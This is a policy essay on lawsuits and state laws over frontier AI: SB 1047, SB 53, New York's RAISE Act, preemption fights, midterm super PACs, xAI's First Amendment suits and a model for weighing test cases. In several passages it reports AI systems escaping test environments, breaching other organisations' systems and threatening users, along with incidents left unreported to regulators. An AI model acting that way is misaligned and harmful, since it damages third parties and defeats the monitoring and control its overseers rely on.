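The main federal antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. It doesn't forbid a company from slowing down by itself, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need more than similar behavior to suggest an agreement. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, but that doesn't prove their companies agreed to one. Companies can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all, because antitrust law protects joint requests to the government.

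If the subscribers could prove an agreement, the companies would have trouble defending it on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies could argue that a pause to fix a security flaw differs from a ban on price competition, and a court might let them show that the pause improves the product. A general agreement to build less capable models would be much harder to defend.

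A win for the subscribers would therefore leave OpenAI free to pause alone again, as it did in July and September, but it could stop several companies from pausing together. Joint pauses are more valuable because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. Antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even an unresolved suit may make company lawyers nervous about safety discussions with competitors. A win for the companies might not help much either, because if the judge found no evidence of an agreement, the ruling would leave open whether such an agreement is legal.

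The subscribers' suit also affects how the nonprofits can end theirs. If the five defendants settled by each promising not to build more capable models, customers could attack the settlement as an agreement among competitors. A court order imposed after a real dispute would carry less of that risk, because the companies would be obeying the judge. Florida's invitation to Altman to join its request raises a similar problem, since a judge may hesitate to decide a case in which both sides want the same result. Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by exempting certain safety agreements from antitrust law, even after a court had ruled for the subscribers.

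## Chosen fights over state AI laws, in legislatures, elections and courts

Advocates tried to regulate frontier AI development through California's legislature two years before the nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to halt it. A state bill can serve some of the purposes of a test case, and even if it fails, its supporters learn which arguments their opponents will use. Companies have since picked their own fights in Congress, a Manhattan primary and federal court.

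### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that works on catastrophic risk, and Encode Justice, a youth organization. California was an obvious place to start because most of the leading developers had their headquarters there, Democrats held large majorities in both houses of the legislature, and Congress was not close to passing its own law.

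The final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model and be able to shut it down. The developer could not have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill also required yearly independent audits, gave companies 72 hours to report safety incidents and protected employees who reported dangers.

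Wiener weakened the bill that summer to reduce opposition. Anthropic had objected to a proposed new agency and to penalties for companies whose models had not yet hurt anyone. Wiener dropped the agency and limited most penalties to cases in which harm had occurred or was imminent. Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he stopped short of endorsing it.

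OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it. So did some people whom advocates could not dismiss as protecting their profits. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would hurt academic and open research, because developers might stop publishing their models if they could be held liable for what others did with modified copies. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the Hollywood performers' union.

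Both houses passed the bill by wide margins in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He also said that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. California's legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years, so the wide margins did not help the advocates. They had chosen their state well, but the bill also depended on a governor who had national ambitions and wanted to keep a large technology industry in the state.

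### The governor's expert report

That month, Newsom asked three experts to advise the state on rules for generative AI: Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Their group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the following June. The report took no position on any bill, but it gave legislators several things they could use.

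Bommasani and colleagues responded to the complaint that AI catastrophes are hypothetical. They wrote that evidence for policy includes predictions, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. They recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices and testing, and supported legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting incidents after release. They considered thresholds based on computing power "often imperfect but necessary", provided officials could update them.

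The group had asked for comments on a draft from people who disagreed about the danger. They included Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts many predictions of catastrophe. Consulting both sides made the recommendations harder for either to attack. Wiener had introduced SB 53 as a modest whistleblower bill at the start of 2025. He added transparency and reporting duties in July, after the report appeared, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

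### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. As passed, it was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to amendments. Earlier that month, Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, ran headlines describing her as trying to turn the bill "into an SB 53", and then as having gutted it.

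| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Write a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Bans unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
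| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

The two laws that survived mainly require companies to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has broken neither law. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for whom a fine of $1 million is a small expense. SB 53 also covers models used only internally, which the European AI Act may not. Large developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law sets no standard for how securely they must run those models.

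Enforcement of SB 53 also depends on one official, since only California's attorney general can seek fines under the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The company replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

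This dispute would make a good test case, because a judge could decide it by comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company did. But an advocacy group can't easily bring the case. It could try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, as the nonprofits did in November, and argue that breaking SB 53 is an unlawful business practice. OpenAI would answer that legislators deliberately left enforcement to the attorney general.

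### Whether the first defeat helped

The argument that SB 1047's defeat helped rests mostly on timing. The veto led directly to the expert report, which supplied many of SB 53's provisions. The group that wrote the report included one of SB 1047's best-known critics. Anthropic was lukewarm about SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53, and New York's final law then borrowed heavily from California's. The earlier demand for liability and shutdown powers also made a disclosure law look moderate, much as Keck thinks the demand for same-sex marriage made partnership laws look moderate.

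But the final laws dropped the duties that advocates cared most about. Neither requires outside audits or the ability to shut down a model, and neither forbids a dangerous release. SB 53 was supposed to be a first step, but New York's governor used it as the template for cutting down a stronger bill. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that early choices can create lasting "path dependencies". They were arguing for careful early safeguards, but their point also applies to weak ones.

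SB 1047 may also have given the industry a reason to organize. The first serious attempt in Congress to block state AI laws came eight months after the veto, and the first big AI campaign group followed three months later. But legislators in most states had introduced AI bills in 2024, hundreds in all, so companies would have had reason to seek a single national rule even without SB 1047.

Advocates might have got a disclosure law sooner by asking for one. The day before vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data. That suggests he was willing to accept transparency rules in 2024. The defeat probably set advocates back about a year and lost them some goodwill, but it made their second bill better informed. Little evidence suggests that a strong law could have passed in either year. Wiener could start again within months, which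 he could not have done after a bad appellate ruling.

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas promoted a version in the Senate that used federal broadband money to pressure the states. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected because some state laws protect musicians from AI imitations and children from harmful content. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium with exceptions.

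Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recalls how quickly the agreement collapsed. When the deal was announced, the article's author wrote that AI safety advocates kept "losing every single major policy fight". Blackburn abandoned it less than 24 hours later, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. AI safety groups had opposed the moratorium, but so had Republican governors, child safety organizations and most state attorneys general, who did not want to lose their own powers. A moratorium on frontier AI laws alone would have threatened far fewer people and might well have passed.

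SB 53 gave supporters of preemption a new argument. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said the law meant Congress should now create "a unified, national framework", according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. The complaint about conflicting state rules is reasonable in principle, and Bommasani and colleagues also wanted states to work toward consistent requirements. But it applies less to frontier developers, because New York had largely adopted California's approach by the end of the year.

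Republican leaders tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and failed. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force the next month. An executive order can't displace state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a law that would preempt state AI laws.

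### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025. These "super PACs" can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its largest donors. As Stan wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the network aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them.

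The network chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in a heavily Democratic Manhattan district. He was a useful choice because he had sponsored the RAISE Act and his defeat would warn other state legislators. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Bores made this point himself, and that Leading the Future told them it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

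Bores also had wealthy defenders. Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards, gets much of its money from Anthropic. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit affiliated with the network. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, though Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. So the campaign for regulation also relied on a frontier developer, which could benefit from rules that its smaller competitors would find harder to meet.

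Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total lower, at $21.3 million. Either total is more than 40% of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the year's congressional primaries.

Bores lost on June 23 to another assemblymember, Micah Lasher, CBS News reported in *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). The result is hard to read as a vote against regulating AI, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and the AI groups supporting Bores had outspent those attacking him by nearly two to one. But legislators elsewhere may have noticed only that the sponsor of a frontier AI law had attracted $8 million in attacks and lost.

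Leading the Future may have meant the race to set a precedent, but it was expensive and brought the network a lot of bad publicity. Sledge found that the AI super PACs became much more cautious afterward. Shortly before the November election, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, later a plaintiff in the November lawsuit, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked AI and its data centers.

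### The November midterms

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reported that AI companies and their leading executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to political groups that don't disclose their donors. Much less of that money reached congressional races. Stan cites a tracker's estimate that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on candidates who were going to win anyway.

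It spent heavily on only one competitive race, putting $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money, taken together, had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided.

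WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, counted 256 House seats for the Democrats and 169 for the Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found paid messages about holding technology companies accountable in 136 federal and governors' races. Between 2020 and 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and was writing to persuade Democrats to keep campaigning on the issue, but such a large increase is hard to dismiss.

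Most of those messages were about data centers, the cost of living and corruption, with only some about AI's dangers. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The messages and votes are weak evidence of whether voters want rules for frontier models, and the industry's own advertisements are even weaker evidence. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes AI-funded groups praising a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

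Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, agrees that AI decided few people's votes outside some local contests, but thinks the result made strong federal legislation much more likely. He argues that members of Congress should now fear the industry's money less. He expects a bill early in 2027 that is tougher than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption of state law.

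Parts of this forecast are optimistic. Hashim says the super PACs supporting AI safety "won big", but Stan cites a tally of close races in which most Republicans backed by either network lost, so the Democratic wave may explain the results better than the AI money does. A bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, including several from Republicans. It would also need President Trump's signature, since the Democrats are far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 even though it had passed the legislature by a large majority.

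State laws should still help safety advocates in those negotiations. A company that faces different rules in several states has more reason to accept a federal standard, and a member of Congress can ask for a strong one in exchange for preempting state laws. Trading away SB 53 would be sensible if the federal law required real testing, but a mistake if it only required disclosure, as SB 53 does.

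The elections also changed who enforces state law. Democrats flipped five state attorney general offices and were on course to hold most such offices, according to Law360's *State AG Race Wins Set To Give Dems Control Of Most Offices*. WilmerHale advised AI companies to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general and to make sure their voluntary promises match what they tell Congress and regulators. The published frameworks that SB 53 requires will give those officials many more promises to check.

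### xAI's case against a disclosure law

Companies that lose in a legislature can go to court. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued over Assembly Bill 2013 at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. The company argued that forcing it to describe its training data violated the First Amendment and took its trade secrets without compensation. After the trial judge refused a preliminary injunction, xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

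The speech claim rests on the principle that the government usually can't make people say things. Judges relax this rule for advertising and product information. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. If *Zauderer* doesn't apply, the state has to meet a much stricter test and usually loses.

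LASST and the 28 scholars and groups who joined its brief want the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer*. According to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's summary of the brief, they compare the training-data rule to ingredient labels and statements of where a product was made. The rule doesn't require companies to hand over the data, their algorithms or their source code. They add that xAI has already complied without apparent harm and can publish any context it likes alongside its training-data summary.

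If judges struck down a law that requires only a short summary of training data, almost no AI disclosure law would be safe. That could make it a useful target, although a plaintiff who wants sympathy would rather attack an expensive or intrusive rule, as the *Heller* team did with Washington's handgun ban. xAI also had reason to be optimistic in this court. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X, another Musk company, against a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought the reports would probably force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

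The appeal matters to AI safety mainly because of SB 53. A list of datasets is easy to describe as factual, but a company's assessment of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon is partly a judgment, and many people in the industry dispute the premise. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make online businesses report on how their services might harm children, because the reports required companies to give opinions about the risk. Lawyers defending SB 53 would have to distinguish that case, perhaps by arguing that the law mostly lets developers choose what their frameworks say and then holds them to it.

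A win for xAI would therefore threaten SB 53 immediately, but a win for California might not protect it. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Assembly Bill 2013 because dataset summaries are purely factual, a company could still argue that risk assessments are not. The judges could also rule against xAI without yet deciding the constitutional question, by finding that a company that has already complied faces no irreparable harm. The ruling will be among the first by an appellate court on AI transparency laws. It would bind federal trial courts in California, but those in New York, where the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, could choose whether to follow it.

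AI safety groups did not choose this case, and some of them might have preferred a first ruling on a law backed by stronger evidence of danger. The law's mildness helps them, though, because it makes the law easier to defend than any other AI disclosure rule they could have hoped for. Filing a brief was an easy way to protect SB 53 without waiting for a direct challenge to it.

### Colorado's law

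In April 2026 xAI also sued over a Colorado law on AI systems that help decide who gets jobs, loans or housing. The law, which the state had passed in 2024 and then postponed, required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI again argued that the state was interfering with speech. The Justice Department joined the suit that month, its first intervention against a state AI law since Trump's order. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted efforts to increase diversity.

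Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before the original took effect. The lawsuit was not the only reason, because Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original and legislators had been trying to agree on them ever since. But xAI and the Justice Department got much of what they wanted without a ruling, so other states can still pass a similar law. Their legislators now know that they may have to defend it against the federal government as well as the companies.

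## Weighing a chosen case against waiting

The argument for bringing test cases early has four premises:

1. Early rulings last for years.
2. Advocates can choose better facts than chance will give them.
3. If advocates don't choose the first cases, their opponents will.
4. Waiting for an accident costs lives, or the accident comes too late to help.

All four are partly true, but how strongly they support suing depends on the kind of case.

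### Early rulings last

A lasting ruling helps only the side that won, so the durability of rulings is also a good reason not to sue until the odds improve. *Plessy* stood for 58 years, and the one-sentence order in *Baker* stood for almost 43. Gay rights groups advised couples to wait in 2008, but two couples soon sued anyway, and AI safety groups have even less control over who sues. They can limit the damage from a loss by suing under statutes, which legislators can amend afterward, as Congress did after *Ledbetter*.

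A ruling on AI may also come too late. *Heller* took nearly five and a half years. At that pace, a suit filed in November 2026 would end in 2032, when the models in the complaint would be long out of date. Statutes have the same problem. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives the example of a 1992 law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. A ruling that developers must monitor their models during tests would stay useful longer than one about a particular model. A preliminary injunction would come much sooner but is hard to get.

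### Advocates can choose better facts

The NAACP chose Topeka because its black and white schools were roughly equal, and that case would not have reached the Supreme Court by chance. But advocates often have few plaintiffs to choose from, and chance sometimes produces a better case than they could. The Hugging Face breach, for example, is nearly as good a test case on careless AI testing as anyone could have designed, because OpenAI admitted the main facts and the victim was another company.

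Choosing a case also means turning down weak ones and preparing for a strong one. A group that already has lawyers, expert witnesses and a legal theory can offer to represent the next hospital or university that an AI agent breaks into. In *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, a barrister suggests building a database of AI experts who could testify in court. The database would cost little and would help whether advocates sue early or wait.

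### Opponents will choose if advocates don't

Companies have already chosen several fights, including xAI's suits against California and Colorado. An opinion piece published by the National Education Policy Center describes an industry strategy of suing states, adding preemption to bills that Congress has to pass, and delaying regulation until AI products are too embedded to restrain. The piece is hostile to the industry, but the lawsuits and the attempt to attach preemption to the defense bill fit its description.

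But suing first would not have prevented any of this. xAI would have challenged California's disclosure law whatever AI safety groups did, and a nuisance suit would not have answered xAI's First Amendment argument. Companies rarely ask a court to rule on how carefully they must test their models, because they would rather have no ruling. On that question, the greater risk is that other plaintiffs will sue with weak facts. The premise therefore supports defending good laws against company lawsuits more than it supports filing new lawsuits.

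Both sides may soon want to be the first to raise in court the question of what would survive a federal preemption law. Congress could displace state AI laws but spare "generally applicable" ones, which might include the rules on negligence and nuisance. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), the legal research group LawAI found no earlier cases that did much to clarify what the phrase would mean for AI, and expected the answer to take years. If Congress passes such a law, a company would want the first ruling to come from a broad nuisance claim against frontier development, while an advocate would prefer an ordinary negligence claim by someone whose computers an AI agent had damaged.

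### Waiting for an accident costs lives

Suing early saves lives only if the suit succeeds, and judges have usually rejected suits over disasters that hadn't happened. An accident gives a plaintiff evidence and may give legislators a reason to vote for a bill. The accident doesn't have to be deadly, since the Hugging Face breach led to bills and investigations even though it killed nobody.

But waiting for an accident only works if people learn that it happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents that people learned of only later, one in May 2026 involving the coding service RubyGems and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident to European regulators and hasn't said whether it reported the Australian one. According to the complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies, OpenAI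 didn't discover the July escape until days after it happened. Advocates who prefer to wait therefore need rules on monitoring and reporting before they can rely on accidents.

### Building capacity and gathering evidence

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid restricting AI much in the short term while preparing to regulate it well. Preparing means hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing, sharing information and writing flexible legal powers, all of which can take years. Governments that start only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on this preparation, because even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted could be worth its cost if AI changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

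They worry about early restrictions because governments predict technology badly and find it hard to change rules they have already chosen. They also doubt that stopping research in democracies would make the world safer if authoritarian states continued. On this view, a court order halting frontier development would be a poor first step because it would commit a judge to one answer and leave the government no better informed. In April 2026 they wrote that the most sweeping proposals had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. The summer's incidents and the midterms have since improved the prospects for regulation, though probably not enough for a ban.

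Their plan depends on someone recognizing when stronger rules are needed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, explain why this may never happen. Companies hold much of the evidence and can choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Legislators who wait for proof of danger before requiring disclosure may therefore never see that proof.

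Casper and colleagues also show that industries have used the demand for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." The argument is weaker for AI, because scientists already had strong evidence against smoking by then, while the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is much less settled. But Casper and colleagues' case doesn't depend on proving the danger. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. Uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about substantive rules such as bans, but also a reason to adopt process rules such as labels.

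Winter and Bullock would accept many process rules too, since they want governments to have better information. Advocates on either side can therefore support lawsuits that defend or enforce duties to test, document and report, but they disagree about suits that ask a judge to prohibit something.

### A simple calculation

The choice between suing and waiting also depends on how the possible gains compare with the possible losses. Let p be the chance of winning, W the value of a win, L the harm from a bad precedent, M the political gain from losing, and C the cost of the case. Then:

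Value of suing = pW + (1 − p)(M − L) − C

Suppose W is 100, L is 30, M is 15 and C is 5. These numbers and those that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI cases. The value of suing is then 115p − 20, which is positive when p is above about 0.17. If the alternative is prepared waiting with a value of 20, suing is better only when p is above about 0.35.

The lower threshold applies to a group that can sue and prepare at the same time, and the higher one applies to a group whose lawsuit would use up the money and people it needs to prepare. AI safety groups are small, so the higher threshold often applies to them.

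The table shows how the threshold of 0.35 changes if one input is half or twice as large.

| Input | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a win (100) | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Value of prepared waiting (20) | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Harm from a bad precedent (30) | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Political gain from losing (15) | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Cost of the case (5) | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The harm from a bad precedent varies far more than the other estimates, so in practice it matters more than the value of a win, which would matter most if every estimate could be wrong by the same factor. A dismissal because the plaintiffs lost no money might do harm of only 2, lowering the threshold to 0.14, while a ruling that the Constitution protects AI development might do harm of 300, raising the threshold to 0.81. Before filing, advocates should therefore spend more time working out how they might lose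 than refining the budget.

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI shows that losing a case can do little harm. Musk claimed that the company had betrayed the purpose of his $38 million donation by becoming a for-profit business. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. The jury decided nothing about AI safety, but witnesses had by then testified about the race between companies and the early struggles over who would control OpenAI. Musk owned a competitor, so he had his own reasons for wanting that testimony. Depoorter's theory that losing can help doesn't cover who will benefit.

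### Three kinds of AI case

When a company challenges a disclosure law, the case will go ahead whether or not AI safety groups take part, and a loss would do the same harm either way. The groups therefore need to consider only how much their help improves the state's chances. Suppose a win is worth 40, a loss does harm of 60 but brings a political gain of 10, and a friend-of-the-court brief takes effort worth 0.5. A win is then 90 better than a loss, so a brief that raises the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth 0.9, which is more than the effort it takes. Few other uses of a lawyer's time are likely to do as well.

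An injury claim with a present victim has better odds than most suits over future danger, and it rests on familiar law. Tech Justice Law's premise is that conduct illegal for a person should not become immune because it happened through software. Suppose such a case has an even chance of winning, with W at 60, L at 20, M at 15 and C at 3. It is worth 24.5 if it reaches a ruling. If there is also a 50 percent chance that it settles first and does nothing for the wider cause, its value falls to about 11, less than the 20 from prepared waiting. An AI safety group should therefore usually let commercial firms pay for these suits and contribute expert witnesses or briefs. Even when lawyers work for a share of the winnings, someone may have to pay other expenses. *Litigate-for-Impact*, a funding appeal on the forum LessWrong, lists expert witnesses, depositions and sometimes physical security.

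An order to halt frontier development would be worth far more. Suppose a win is worth 500, the chance of winning is 3 percent, the publicity from losing is worth 40 and the case costs 10. If any loss would rest on a narrow ground and do harm of 20, suing is worth about 24. If any loss would bring a broad appeals court opinion that does harm of 100, suing is worth about −53. Suing therefore beats doing nothing only if the chance that a loss is broad is below about 31 percent, and it beats prepared waiting only if that chance is below about 6 percent.

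Larger stakes don't settle the question, because they raise all three numbers. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could argue that 500 is far too low for W, and that a large enough W justifies suing at almost any odds. But if survival depends on stopping AI development, a precedent that blocks a future law against it would be just as harmful, and preparing for that law would also be worth much more.

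A halt might also achieve less than its supporters expect. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports a debate about banning new data centers, in which Holly Buck argued that a moratorium would change where and how companies develop AI without stopping it. Aaron Regunberg replied that a moratorium was "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control. His argument suits a legislature, which can lift a moratorium in exchange for better rules. It applies less well to a lawsuit, because four nonprofits can settle their own case but can't negotiate a law for everyone else.

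### What AI safety writers and lawyers say

People who write about AI safety have paid little attention to lawsuits. The barrister found few posts about law on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where much of the discussion takes place. The barrister also argued that AI safety now lacks political will more than research, and that lawyers can help build that will because they know how to persuade judges, legislators and journalists.

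The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the best-known case for suing over AI risk. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he says liability should give companies a reason to take the right amount of care. He thinks existing law may not do this, but could with some changes to liability rules. Advocates could also ask legislators for those changes.

*Legal assistance for victims of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports lawsuits for different reasons. Besides helping victims, they might scare off investors and new competitors, damage AI companies' reputations and start policy debates. Some advocates would also fund suits by artists whose work the companies used for training, because anything that makes AI more expensive might slow it down. But the artists might be satisfied with being paid and asked for consent, and the companies could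 then go on building models that are just as dangerous.

Critics say a serious suit against a large technology company costs millions of dollars and often ends in a confidential settlement. They also think companies will work hardest on whatever exposes them to the most damages, which may have little to do with catastrophic risk. These criticisms are convincing for injury suits but don't apply to the November suit, which seeks no damages. Critics also worry that lawsuits will alienate sympathetic people inside the companies. That is a real drawback, though employees who want stricter testing might find it easier to get if their employer feared a lawsuit.

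In September 2026, two months before the nonprofits sued, attorneys urged caution in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, an article on whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster. The history of such suits supports their caution.

Even people who favor liability disagree about its form. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group, recommended to the US Senate that developers be strictly liable for some severe harms, such as AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability* argues that researchers should instead work out how to turn good safety ideas into legal duties. This advice is useful for anyone planning a test case, because a judge deciding whether OpenAI tested its models carelessly needs to know what careful testing looks like. If researchers publish a clear standard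 for isolating and monitoring models, a plaintiff can show where the company fell short, and legislators can copy the standard into a bill.

### The ethics of seeking a case

Advocates must not cause harm to get a better case, or allow harm they could prevent. A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's test environment should report it, even if a model's escape would make a strong test case. Lawyers who learn that a chatbot is encouraging someone to attempt suicide should get that person help before they think about evidence. No one should welcome a disaster because it may change the law, a temptation that also arises in the debate over warning shots.

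Some arranged cases are acceptable. Homer Plessy agreed in advance to be arrested. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court let a black woman sue over false statements about vacant apartments, although she had asked about them only to test whether the company discriminated. A researcher could similarly use their own computers to test the safeguards that a company advertises for its AI agent. Nobody else would be at risk, and the result might show that the company had deceived its customers.

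When the client has been injured, the calculation can mislead, because the political gain from losing goes to the movement, not the client. To avoid neglecting clients in the way Bell described, lawyers can ask whether the case would be worth bringing for the client if M were zero. They should also tell the client if a funder hopes to frighten investors or obtain a precedent, and accept the client's decision to settle.

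It is harder to say whether a court should decide a question this large. A trial judge in San Francisco hears from the parties and anyone who files a brief, but an order to halt frontier AI would affect workers, patients waiting for new medicines, and people in countries with no say in California's laws. The nonprofits can answer that a few companies are already making the decision for everyone. In their complaint, quoted by ABC News, they say that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

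The companies lack a mandate, but that doesn't give the judge one. Still, California's legislators wrote the Unfair Competition Law in broad terms, and they can narrow it if they dislike a ruling under it. They couldn't undo a ruling that the First Amendment protects AI development by changing a statute, so the companies would be asking judges to take more power away from voters than the nonprofits are.

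Plaintiffs can also ask for orders that leave more of the decision to legislators. A judge could hold a company to the promises in its own published safety framework, or require monitoring during tests until the legislature sets a standard. An indefinite ban on more capable models is much harder to justify, because the judge would be deciding how much risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and people who disagreed could not vote the order down.
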